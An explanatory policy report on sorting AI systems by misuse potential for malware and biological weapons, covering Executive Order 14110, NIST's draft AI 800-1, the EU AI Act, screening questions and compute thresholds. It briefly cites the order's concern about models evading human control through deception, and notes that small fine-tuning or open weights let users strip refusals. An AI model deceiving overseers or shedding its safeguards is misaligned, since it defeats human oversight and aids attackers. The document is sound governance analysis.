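# Classifying AI Systems by Misuse Potential: Consumer Applications, Malware and Biological Weapons

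## What "dual use" means for AI, and why systems need sorting

Goods, knowledge or technology are dual use if they serve legitimate purposes but can also help someone cause serious harm. The term comes from export control, where it covers goods with both civilian and military uses, such as a precision machine tool that can cut parts for an airliner or a missile. Governments keep lists of controlled goods, described by their technical properties. A firm that wants to export a listed item applies for a licence, and the licensing office asks who the buyer is and how they intend to use it.

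Biologists and their funders later borrowed the term for research. A study of how a virus spreads between animals may help vaccine makers, but also someone who wants to cause an outbreak. In 2012 the US government labelled a small share of such work "dual use research of concern", meaning research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or national security. The policy covered only seven kinds of experiment on fifteen named agents and toxins, so most work with microbes fell outside it.

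A dual-use capability of an AI system is one that serves legitimate purposes but could also help someone cause serious harm. The usual example is skill at finding flaws in software, which defenders need to repair a program and intruders need to break in. Control lists work badly for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. An official can check a machine tool's precision on its data sheet, but there is no equivalent for the model abilities that matter. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists this among the main difficulties of the field. Models tend to improve with more training data, computation and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), but these quantities only roughly predict what a model will be able to do. Other firms also build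 the model into products that its developer never considered, so the developer cannot easily foresee every misuse.

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost, run it where the developer can't monitor it, and train it further for a new purpose. An exporter can refuse individual customers, but a developer that publishes weights for download supplies everyone at once, and NIST warns that its options for recalling the model are then "severely limited". A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and answers requests over the internet can still watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model.

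### Model, system and application

In everyday speech, "an AI" can mean a trained network, the software around it or the product on a phone. A *model* is the trained network alone. It takes an input, such as a question about bread, and produces an output. A *system* is the model together with its tools and safeguards, such as a web search tool and a filter against abusive text. An *application* is the product that a user sees, such as a recipe assistant in a supermarket's app, and one model may be used in thousands of applications.

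A product's safeguards can make it much harder to misuse than the model it runs on. A recipe assistant that answers only cooking questions offers a would-be attacker very little, even if the underlying model could help them far more when reached by another route. NIST therefore suggests that testers examine the model without safeguards, the model with safeguards, and the model inside a finished product.

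### Misuse, baseline and uplift

*Misuse* means deliberately using a system to do harm. A café owner who has the recipe assistant write fake bad reviews of a rival is misusing it. If the assistant gives the wrong quantity of salt and spoils a loaf, that is a fault in the system, not misuse.

The *baseline* is what a person could do without the model. A novice baker has cookbooks, a search engine and perhaps a helpful neighbour. *Uplift* is how much more the person achieves with the model than without it. If six in ten novices bake a decent loaf with a search engine and eight in ten do with the model, the uplift is two in ten. Someone who saw only the eight successes would credit the model with six loaves that the novices could have baked anyway.

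NIST applies the same subtraction to harm and calls the result "marginal risk", meaning the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces beyond the risk from existing tools. Risk here combines the probability of a harm with its magnitude. A model may contribute only modestly to the risk of a grave harm, because a serious attack usually requires several tasks and the model helps with only some of them. Existing controls on physical materials can affect the risk more than the model does.

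In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder. Money, training, materials and staff are rungs the actor already has, and a model may add more. It may also leave gaps that text cannot fill, since explaining a laboratory process does not provide a laboratory. The same model can therefore pose very different risks when used by a novice, a trained specialist or a state programme, and a figure for uplift, the added help a model gives, means little unless the tester says which actor it applies to. Musheno accordingly defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A high score in a virology examination is not enough to show that it does.

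### The definition in Executive Order 14110

The phrase "dual-use foundation model" entered US policy on 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build. To count as dual-use under the order, a model had to have broad training data, generally learn by self-supervision (from the data itself, without human labels), contain at least tens of billions of parameters and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also had to show high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such performance:

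- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The last example concerns the behaviour of the AI itself, while the other two concern what a person might do with it.

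Two clauses made the definition stricter than it first appears. A model qualified if someone could easily modify it to reach the dangerous level of performance, even if it fell short at release. It also qualified even if the developer had added safeguards. A chatbot that refused every question about weapons could still contain a dual-use foundation model, because the definition was based on the model's underlying abilities.

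The definition proved hard to apply. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a set of comments to NIST from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers had publicly released at least 180 models that met the conditions on size and training method, or about 120 excluding narrow models, such as those for biological sequences alone. They thought that few of these models, if any, presented serious risks at the time, a judgement that predates the current generation of models. Sorting the models therefore depended almost entirely on the condition about performance at dangerous tasks. This condition was also the vaguest, and they expected that some companies might respond with too much caution. They also saw that the definition could miss biological design tools, specialised models that predict or design molecules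 such as proteins, which can have considerable dual-use potential without being foundation models. They advised NIST to name clear inclusions and exclusions but leave some ambiguity, since nobody yet knew exactly which models posed serious risks.

### NIST's draft guidance and its status

The order told the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines for testing such models. NIST, part of that department, responded with AI 800-1 and published the first draft in July 2024. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts commented on it, and the second draft followed on 15 January 2025. The new draft put more emphasis on marginal risk and included long appendices on biological, chemical and cyber misuse.

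The voluntary guidance recommends that developers write "threat profiles" before training, describing who might misuse the model, through what chain of tasks, where the model would help, and what harm would follow. The developer then estimates the likelihood and impact of each harm against the baseline, measures the model's abilities, tests the safeguards, and decides how to release the model or whether to delay. NIST kept the order's definition. In a footnote to the second draft, it acknowledges that people can also misuse many smaller, domain-specific models, but the guidance does not cover them, so the gap that Schuett and colleagues had pointed out remained.

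Five days after the second draft appeared, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, as he reported to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists the revocation and a further order of 23 January. Section 5 of the January 23 order, in the Federal Register (2025), required the president's advisers to review every policy and action that agencies had taken under Biden's order. NIST still kept the comment period open until 15 March 2025.

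No final version seems to have followed. Digital Policy Alert, a public tracker of regulation, gives the status as "in consultation" in its entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, and lists no step after comments closed. In autumn 2026, the centre's news list at NIST included the second draft and two later documents in the same series, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, but no finished AI 800-1. The list may have omitted it, so this is good evidence but not proof. The draft is still used as a reference, and Musheno cites it in the CSIS paper for its approach to marginal risk.

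The office behind the draft has changed its name twice. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The newest name matches Trump's executive order renaming AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. The office's subject matter has changed less. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main risks the centre will evaluate, under voluntary agreements with developers.

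### Two meanings of "high-risk"

Policy documents use "high-risk" for two different things that are easy to confuse. Often the term refers to a sensitive use. A bank that lets software decide who gets a loan, or an employer that lets it rank applicants, can treat people unfairly or exclude them by mistake. The European Union's AI Act applies the label "high-risk" to such uses, including recruitment and the assessment of creditworthiness. Executive Order 14110 addressed the same concern separately from its definition of a dual-use foundation model, in opening principles that mention discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare.

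In debates about misuse, "high-risk" refers to a capability that could help someone cause mass harm, whatever the product is sold for. A small program that ranks job applications may be high-risk under European law but useless to someone who wants to write malware, while a general chatbot that plays no part in hiring or lending may still give an attacker real help. An assessor judging a sensitive use looks at the application, the decision it affects and the people subject to that decision. To judge a dangerous capability, the assessor looks at what the underlying model can do, who can reach it, and how much it would add to what they can already do. Sorting systems by their potential for malware or biological weapons means assessing capability, so a system that passes may still need strict rules on fairness or accuracy.

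### Two ways to get the sorting wrong

A classifier, whether a company, an auditor or a government office, can restrict a harmless system or release a dangerous one.

Needless restriction first harms legitimate users. A student gets no answer to an ordinary chemistry question, a small company pays for tests its product never needed, and the developer loses customers. In cybersecurity the harm spreads further, because defenders use the same skills as attackers. If a hospital's security staff cannot get a tool that finds flaws, the flaws remain for an intruder to discover, which puts patients at risk too. For this reason, Musheno argues in the CSIS paper against overly restricting AI with cyber skills and for getting it to defenders before attackers have it.

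When a developer releases a dangerous system, the people harmed most may never have used it, such as the victims of an attack. The developer may face lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but it collects the revenue and bears only part of the harm. This is a reason to doubt that commercial judgement alone will correctly decide which systems to release. Officials may be too cautious, since the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster than for a useful product that never appeared.

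The errors also differ in how easily a developer can undo them. A developer can lift a restriction later, although defenders will have lost time, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. NIST suggests that developers leave a margin of safety between their estimate of a release's risk and the risk it may pose in the real world, with a wider margin where the harm is more severe or less certain.

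Applying this kind of caution to every system would burden many harmless ones, because dangerous systems are rare. Suppose 5 systems out of 1,000 could materially help an attacker. A cheap test flags all 5, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 995, or about 50 systems. An office that restricted every flagged system would be wrong about ten times in eleven. NIST notes that cheap early tests can suggest dangerous capabilities that more realistic testing fails to confirm. Its draft recommends using such tests only to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the result is worrying or unclear, the developer moves on to slower, more precise tests.

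## Setting aside the low-risk systems

Most AI systems don't need to be tested for dangerous capabilities. The European Commission classes the vast majority of AI systems used in the EU as minimal or no risk. An estimate from the drafting of the AI Act, which the Commission still quotes in an FAQ, was that 85 per cent of systems would face no requirements. A first screen removes such systems with little effort, so testers can spend their time on the rest.

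The 85 per cent figure comes from sorting systems by what people use them for. An assessor could also classify the application, the model or the company that develops the model. A system that looks harmless under one method may look dangerous under another.

### Classifying by use

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers:

- unacceptable risk: nine banned practices, such as social scoring
- high risk: uses such as recruitment, exam scoring and credit decisions, with strict duties that start in December 2027 for most of them
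- transparency risk: chatbots and deepfakes, where people must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine or with generated content
- minimal or no risk: everything else, including spam filters and video games, with no new rules

*Risk levels*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists personalised product suggestions and customer service chatbots among the applications without particular risks. The Council of the EU puts chatbots one tier higher, under "limited risk". Neither classification depends on which model runs the chatbot.

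The argument for this method is that harm depends on context. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that one general-purpose model can screen tenants, write children's stories and draft legal documents. Tenant screening raises concerns about discrimination, while legal drafting raises concerns about invented facts and client confidentiality. A rule for the whole model has to leave out such details and rely on technical features such as size, which correspond to no particular harm. Rules about technique also encourage evasion. When the EU restricted crops made with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be at least as risky.

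Classifying AI systems by use works poorly for misuse, because regulators rely on the purpose a provider declares, and someone who gets a chatbot to write malware doesn't declare theirs. The law can punish that person afterwards, but Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, objects in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that this may not affect the model's developer. If people used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have 10,000 cases to pursue, and the developer might face no consequences. After a biological attack, any prosecution would also come too late to protect the victims.

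Lawmakers who try to regulate uses of AI in advance have to foresee those uses. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on access to jobs and services. The bill's definition was so broad that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

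Wang and colleagues prefer rules about use, but they accept technical criteria as a last resort if three conditions hold: rules about use are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. Help with biological weapons is a strong candidate for such criteria, since Wang and colleagues single out catastrophic and irreversible damage as cases where remedies after the fact may be inadequate.

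### Classifying by model

Much of what a system could do for an attacker comes from the model inside it, so an assessment of one model is relevant to thousands of applications. Assessors also have few developers to deal with, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these firms keep control of core components that everyone downstream depends on.

The AI Act adds duties of this kind alongside its four tiers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document it and give information to the firms that build on it. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate them and reduce the risks. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more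 than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate other models whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced.

Ball and Ramakrishnan see several problems with using the model as the unit. A system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and on how much computation it uses while answering, so the same model can be stronger in one product than in another. Risk can also come from combining systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks sensitive knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Testing each alone could miss what someone might do with both. A new model is also hard to define, because developers constantly retrain, combine and repackage existing ones.

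Their most serious objection is that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if legal duties began only once they found one.

### Classifying by company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. They compare AI developers with banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail. By contrast, a manufacturer's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it ships. Rules for companies can also cover problems that testing a model would not reveal, such as poor vetting of staff or careless protection of a valuable algorithm. Such rules spare start-ups, and regulators would have few firms to watch, perhaps five to ten in the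 United States.

A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, as they already do in banking and bankruptcy, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms.

But the method is too coarse for sorting systems. A company above the limit sells harmless products as well as powerful ones, so an assessor cannot tell from the company's name which products to test, and a company below the limit may still publish a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, rules for large developers might not be adequate, and they do not have "any very good answer" for the remaining systems. They also leave narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, outside their proposal.

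Lawmakers mix methods of setting aside low-risk systems. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison that runs to June 2026, US state bills often combine a measure of training computation with a measure of cost or revenue. The EU sets its thresholds lower than these bills do and can also designate smaller models directly.

A misuse screen has a narrower purpose than a law. It assesses what a particular person could get from a particular product. The assessor naturally starts with the system, because that is what the person uses, and then identifies the model it runs on.

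### Why "consumer" is not a risk category

The term "consumer AI" describes who a product is for and doesn't settle whether it is safe. For example, an online shop and a software company might both rent the same frontier model through an API, a connection that lets one firm's program send requests to another's. If the shop used it to build a shopping assistant and the software company used it to build a coding agent for hobbyists, both would be consumer products.

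The products differ in the system around the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) counts the interface and the databases that the model consults as parts of that system. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator adds to each request, is also part of the system. So are filters, though a filter that is itself a trained network may count as a model in its own right.

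Our two products use the same model but have little else in common. The shopping assistant receives a question about shoes, searches the shop's catalogue and returns a short answer after a filter removes anything off-topic. It may also have permission to add shoes to a basket. The coding agent can open files, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The agent would be far more useful to a person with bad intentions, because it can carry out several steps of a task and check its own work.

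The components added around a model can also make a product more harmful than the model itself. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model, because components they had added drew out the obscene content.

An AI system's misuse potential depends as much on access as on tools. If a model's developer offers a general chatbot to anyone with an email address, someone who wants the full model has no need to go through a shopping assistant built on it, so the assistant adds almost nothing to what that person can already do. But if the developer checks its customers' identities and closes suspicious accounts, a badly filtered shopping assistant that needs no login could become the easier way to reach the model.

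### Five screening questions

No regulator prescribes the following screen in this form, but it brings together distinctions that the laws and papers already make:

1. Is the system narrow or general?
2. Does it draw on a model that could matter?
3. Can users reach that model's full abilities?
4. Can the system act through tools or run code?
5. Can anyone modify the model after release?

A system that performs one defined task, such as sorting photographs, is narrow whatever its size. PYMNTS, a trade news site, reported that the Commission's guidance does not count models trained only to transcribe speech as general-purpose, even if they took as much computation to train as a general-purpose model. Wang and colleagues still count a general-purpose model as general-purpose after fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, because it keeps the broad internal representation it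 learned first. An assessor should also consider the task itself, since a system with only one ability can be dangerous if that ability concerns toxins.

To judge whether a model could matter, the assessor needs to know which model the system uses. Product pages often omit this, but the supplier should know. At this stage, a model could matter unless there are good grounds to rule it out. This includes general models at or near the frontier and specialised models in biology or computer security.

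The question about full abilities concerns what the system returns to the user. A system that returns a score between 0 and 100 exposes almost none of its model's abilities, while one that returns free text may expose nearly all of them, especially if only a system prompt keeps it on topic. A system prompt instructs the model but doesn't remove any of its abilities.

Tools let a system carry out tasks as well as give advice. According to the European Commission's FAQ, autonomy and tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as a systemic risk. Permissions deserve the same attention, because a tool that reads a shop's stock list is very different from one that can send network traffic anywhere.

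How a model can be modified depends mainly on who holds its weights. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers control of the weights as one criterion for regulating firms that adapt other firms' models. If a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the original developer is probably better placed to manage the risk. The paper also warns that changes that need little computation may still increase risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as a provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training computation. This threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it doesn't measure misuse potential, because a much smaller change could remove a model's refusals.

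The assessor can set aside a narrow system if its task is unrelated to weapons or intrusion and it does not use a model capable enough to raise concern. The assessor can also set aside an application that does use such a model, if the application gives users only a small part of the model's abilities, no powerful tools, and no way to modify the model. The model itself must still be assessed, and its developer is responsible for it. If the assessor cannot answer a question about a system, the system stays under assessment until someone can.

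### Five cases

| Case | Narrow or general? | Model that could matter? | Full abilities within reach? | Tools or code? | Open to modification? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Spam filter | Narrow | No | No | No | No | Leaves |
| B. Recipe assistant on a frontier model, through an API | Narrow product, general model | Yes | No, if the limits hold | Recipe search only | No | Application leaves, model stays |
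| C. The same model offered to the public, with code execution | General | Yes | Yes, apart from what safeguards block | Yes | Not the weights | Stays |
| D. Biological design tool trained with modest compute | Narrow | Possibly | Yes | Usually not | Yes, if the weights are public | Stays |
| E. Open-weight general model, months behind the frontier | General | Yes | Yes | Users can add them | Yes | Stays |

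The spam filter (A) reads an email and returns a verdict. A spammer could send it test messages to learn which get through, but that would be a nuisance, far short of mass harm. The risk would be much the same if the supplier had built the filter on a language model, as long as users saw only the verdict. The system would need to be assessed again if the supplier turned it into an inbox assistant that answered questions and sent replies.

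The assessor can set aside the recipe assistant (B) only if its limits work, and harmless requests are enough to test them. If the assistant also writes a letter to the tax office and a program that sorts names, users can reach much more of the model than the supermarket intended. The assistant may then also be a general-purpose system in law. Under Recital 100 of the AI Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 100*, the test is whether a system built on a general-purpose model "has the capability to serve a variety of purposes". The supermarket can narrow the assistant again, for instance by having it choose from a fixed collection of recipes. Otherwise, the assistant should be tested with the other general systems.

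The public version of the frontier model (C) stays on the list for testing, regardless of how it is advertised. Families may use it mostly for homework and holiday plans, but anyone with an account can ask it about anything and have it run the code it writes. The developer's safeguards may turn out to be good enough, but we can't assume that before testing them.

The biological design tool (D) shows why a screen should not consider only size and generality. Its developer may be a university group with a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law, and its training may fall below every computation threshold. Protein sequences do not seem to be language, images or video in the sense of the Commission's guidelines, so the EU's duties for general-purpose models probably do not apply either. Yet the tool's purpose may be close to the harm in question. Many such tools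 will prove harmless, and a screen can immediately set aside one that only ranks enzymes for washing powder. A biologist should make that judgement, because a general assessor may not recognise which functions matter for pathogens or toxins.

Company-based rules are most likely to miss the older open-weight model (E). Although it is some months behind, it may match a model that counted as frontier less than a year earlier. Its users can also remove the safeguards and connect it to tools. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) credits open models with benefits for innovation, competition, privacy and science, but notes that they may be more open to misuse. European law reflects some of this concern by exempting providers of free and open-source models from several documentation duties only if the model does not pose systemic risk. Model E can leave the process later if tests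 show that it adds little to what people could do without it. Each published fine-tuned version needs its own assessment, at least where the new training data concerns biology or intrusion.

### What brings a system back

Reviewers should reassess a system they set aside as low-risk when one of the answers that led to that decision changes. The supplier may switch to a more capable model, add a tool, loosen a filter or let customers fine-tune the model. Sometimes the change is made by someone other than the supplier, for example when the developer of a closed model publishes its weights.

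According to the European Commission's FAQ, changes to an AI system have, in principle, no legal consequences unless the system is high-risk. Spam filters and recipe assistants are not high-risk, so the law may not prompt anyone to reassess them after a change. The assessor therefore needs to record which model each system used and which limits justified setting it aside. The supplier should agree to report changes to the model or the limits, because the assessor may have no other way to find out.

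## Using training compute and company size as a first filter

An assessor screening a product has to decide whether its model could pose a misuse risk. For general models, lawmakers usually start with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Many laws then exempt smaller companies from the heavier duties, measuring size by revenue or research spending.

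### Why laws start from compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training starts, because it has to choose the network's size, collect the data and reserve the chips. The EU's AI Act relies on this by requiring a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that a model will reach it. At that stage there may be no finished model to test for dangerous abilities. Outsiders can also check a compute figure to some extent, since a cloud company knows how many chips it rented out and for how long.

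Compute also roughly tracks general capability. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that language models' error in predicting the next piece of text fell smoothly as compute, data and parameters grew. Models with lower error tend to do better across a wide range of tasks, but error is a much weaker guide to any single skill, such as virology or network intrusion.

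The number of parameters alone is less reliable. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared two DeepMind models trained with about the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tasks, although a rule based on parameters would have rated Gopher four times higher.

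### Estimating the compute of a training run

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. As the network processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing tokens with one another in a long text.

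Three examples show the range:

- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP
- 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens: 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The 70-billion and 405-billion models are the same size as two models in Meta's Llama 3 family. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the larger one was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the formula gives the same compute for that number of tokens. The 40-billion model is Evo 2, a genome model whose tokens are single letters of DNA. *Genome Modeling and Design Across All Domains of Life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) reports its size and training data.

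Some models use only part of their network for each token, so the number of parameters in the formula should be the number used per token, not the total. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the correct estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total would give 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

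Developers of closed models now rarely publish either number. Outsiders can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of time the chips spent on useful work. Each of these figures may be a guess, so the estimate can easily be off by a factor of two. An error of that size matters mainly for models close to a legal threshold.

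### The lines in law and in proposals

US lawmakers have mostly settled on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use it, as do several bills that never became law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that one of these, Utah's HB 286, died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House opposed it. Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes another, a June 2026 discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, which is now before the House of Representatives.

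In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a lower compute threshold and a test of company size. A developer can meet the size test through either its AI revenue or its research spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| Law or proposal | Status in late 2026 | Training compute above | Company size or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
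| EU guidelines: general-purpose model | In force | 10^23 | None |
| EU AI Act: presumed systemic risk | In force | 10^25 | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 | Above $500 million annual revenue |
| Executive Order 14110: general models | Revoked | 10^26 | None |
| Executive Order 14110: models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked | 10^23 | None |
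| FRONTIER Act | House bill | 10^26 | Two higher tiers, by revenue and spending |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Above $500 million annual revenue |
| Utah HB 286 | Failed | 10^26 | Heaviest duties from $500 million a year |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | 10^25 | Above $500 million a year in AI revenue, or above $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
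| AI Kill Switch Act | US bill | Uses cost instead | $100 million training cost |

The 405-billion-parameter model is above the EU and Anthropic thresholds, but it would need almost three times as much compute to reach 10^26 operations. The 70-billion-parameter model is below both thresholds. If its developer had continued training it to 24 trillion tokens, it would have crossed 10^25 operations with the same number of parameters.

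Training Evo 2 took about 22 times as much compute as the revoked order's threshold for biological models, but less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. None of the thresholds in the table that are still in force is specific to biological data.

The same training run can fall above or below a cost threshold depending on the hourly price of chips. Meta reported that its 405-billion-parameter model took 30.84 million chip-hours to train. At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek used to estimate its own training costs, the run would cost about $62 million, well below the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold. At $3.25 an hour, it would cost slightly more than $100 million. As chips improve, $100 million also buys more compute, so larger and larger training runs fall below a fixed cost threshold.

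### The company tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill would define a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Frontier developers of any size would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.

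The bill adds two tiers for bigger companies. It measures both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and includes a company's affiliates:

| Tier | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework and have an outside auditor check compliance |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety practices are adequate |

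The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the same figures. The large tier's revenue test is $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, which is far easier to meet than California's annual $500 million. For most developers, the $1 billion in spending would be harder to meet. Including affiliates also makes it harder for a developer to avoid a tier by dividing its business among subsidiaries.

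On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the bill that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Neither account mentions any change to the company tiers. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so the July bill is still the best source for the figures.

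### How the filter fails

A compute threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, examined models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the central rate continued, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.3 × 10^25 in two years. The compute needed would fall by a factor of about 3 at the slow end of the range and about 28 at the fast end. The study measured how well models predict text, so the rate could be quite different for a skill such as finding software flaws. An assessor can check whether the threshold still works by giving the same test to models on both sides of it and seeing whether the smaller ones have caught up.

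The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it. They would have to review the threshold at least every two years and, under the U.S. House of Representatives text, take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms would usually be a reason to lower the threshold, since a smaller training run could then produce the same abilities. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, supports the bill but wants officials to be able to move the threshold in either direction. The European Commission can already do so under the AI Act, which mentions algorithmic improvements as a possible reason.

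If chips became so cheap that many ordinary firms could train models with more than 10^26 operations, and tests showed that these models were harmless, a fixed line would burden firms for no benefit. That is a reason to let officials raise the line, but it doesn't justify forbidding them to lower it.

Distillation can also produce a capable model that falls below a compute threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher", so the student acquires some of the teacher's skill without repeating its training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of its R1 model. A student with 7 billion parameters solved 55.5 per cent of the problems in a US mathematics competition, more than an earlier reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Even training a 7-billion-parameter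 model on 20 trillion tokens takes only 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The FRONTIER Act counts the compute used for a model's original training and later modifications, which seems to leave out the compute spent on a separate teacher model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. If a small model does far better than others of its size, that is a reason to ask the developer where its training data came from.

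Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses when someone runs it. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and choose the best attempt. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that a smaller model given extra compute of this kind could beat a model 14 times its size at the same total compute, on problems where the smaller model already had some success. On the hardest problems, extra training was more effective. A user with money to spend may therefore get much more from a model than its training compute suggests. Testers can look for this by checking whether a model's score keeps rising as they allow it more time or more attempts.

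Specialised biological models, like the design tool in the earlier screen, may fall outside US definitions as well as European ones. The FRONTIER Act covers only models that learn from broad data, are designed for general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A genome model such as Evo 2 may not meet these conditions, however much compute is used to train it. The revoked order addressed this problem by setting a separate compute threshold for biological models, but many would fall below it. Training a protein model with 3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes only 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about a twentieth of the order's 10^23 threshold.

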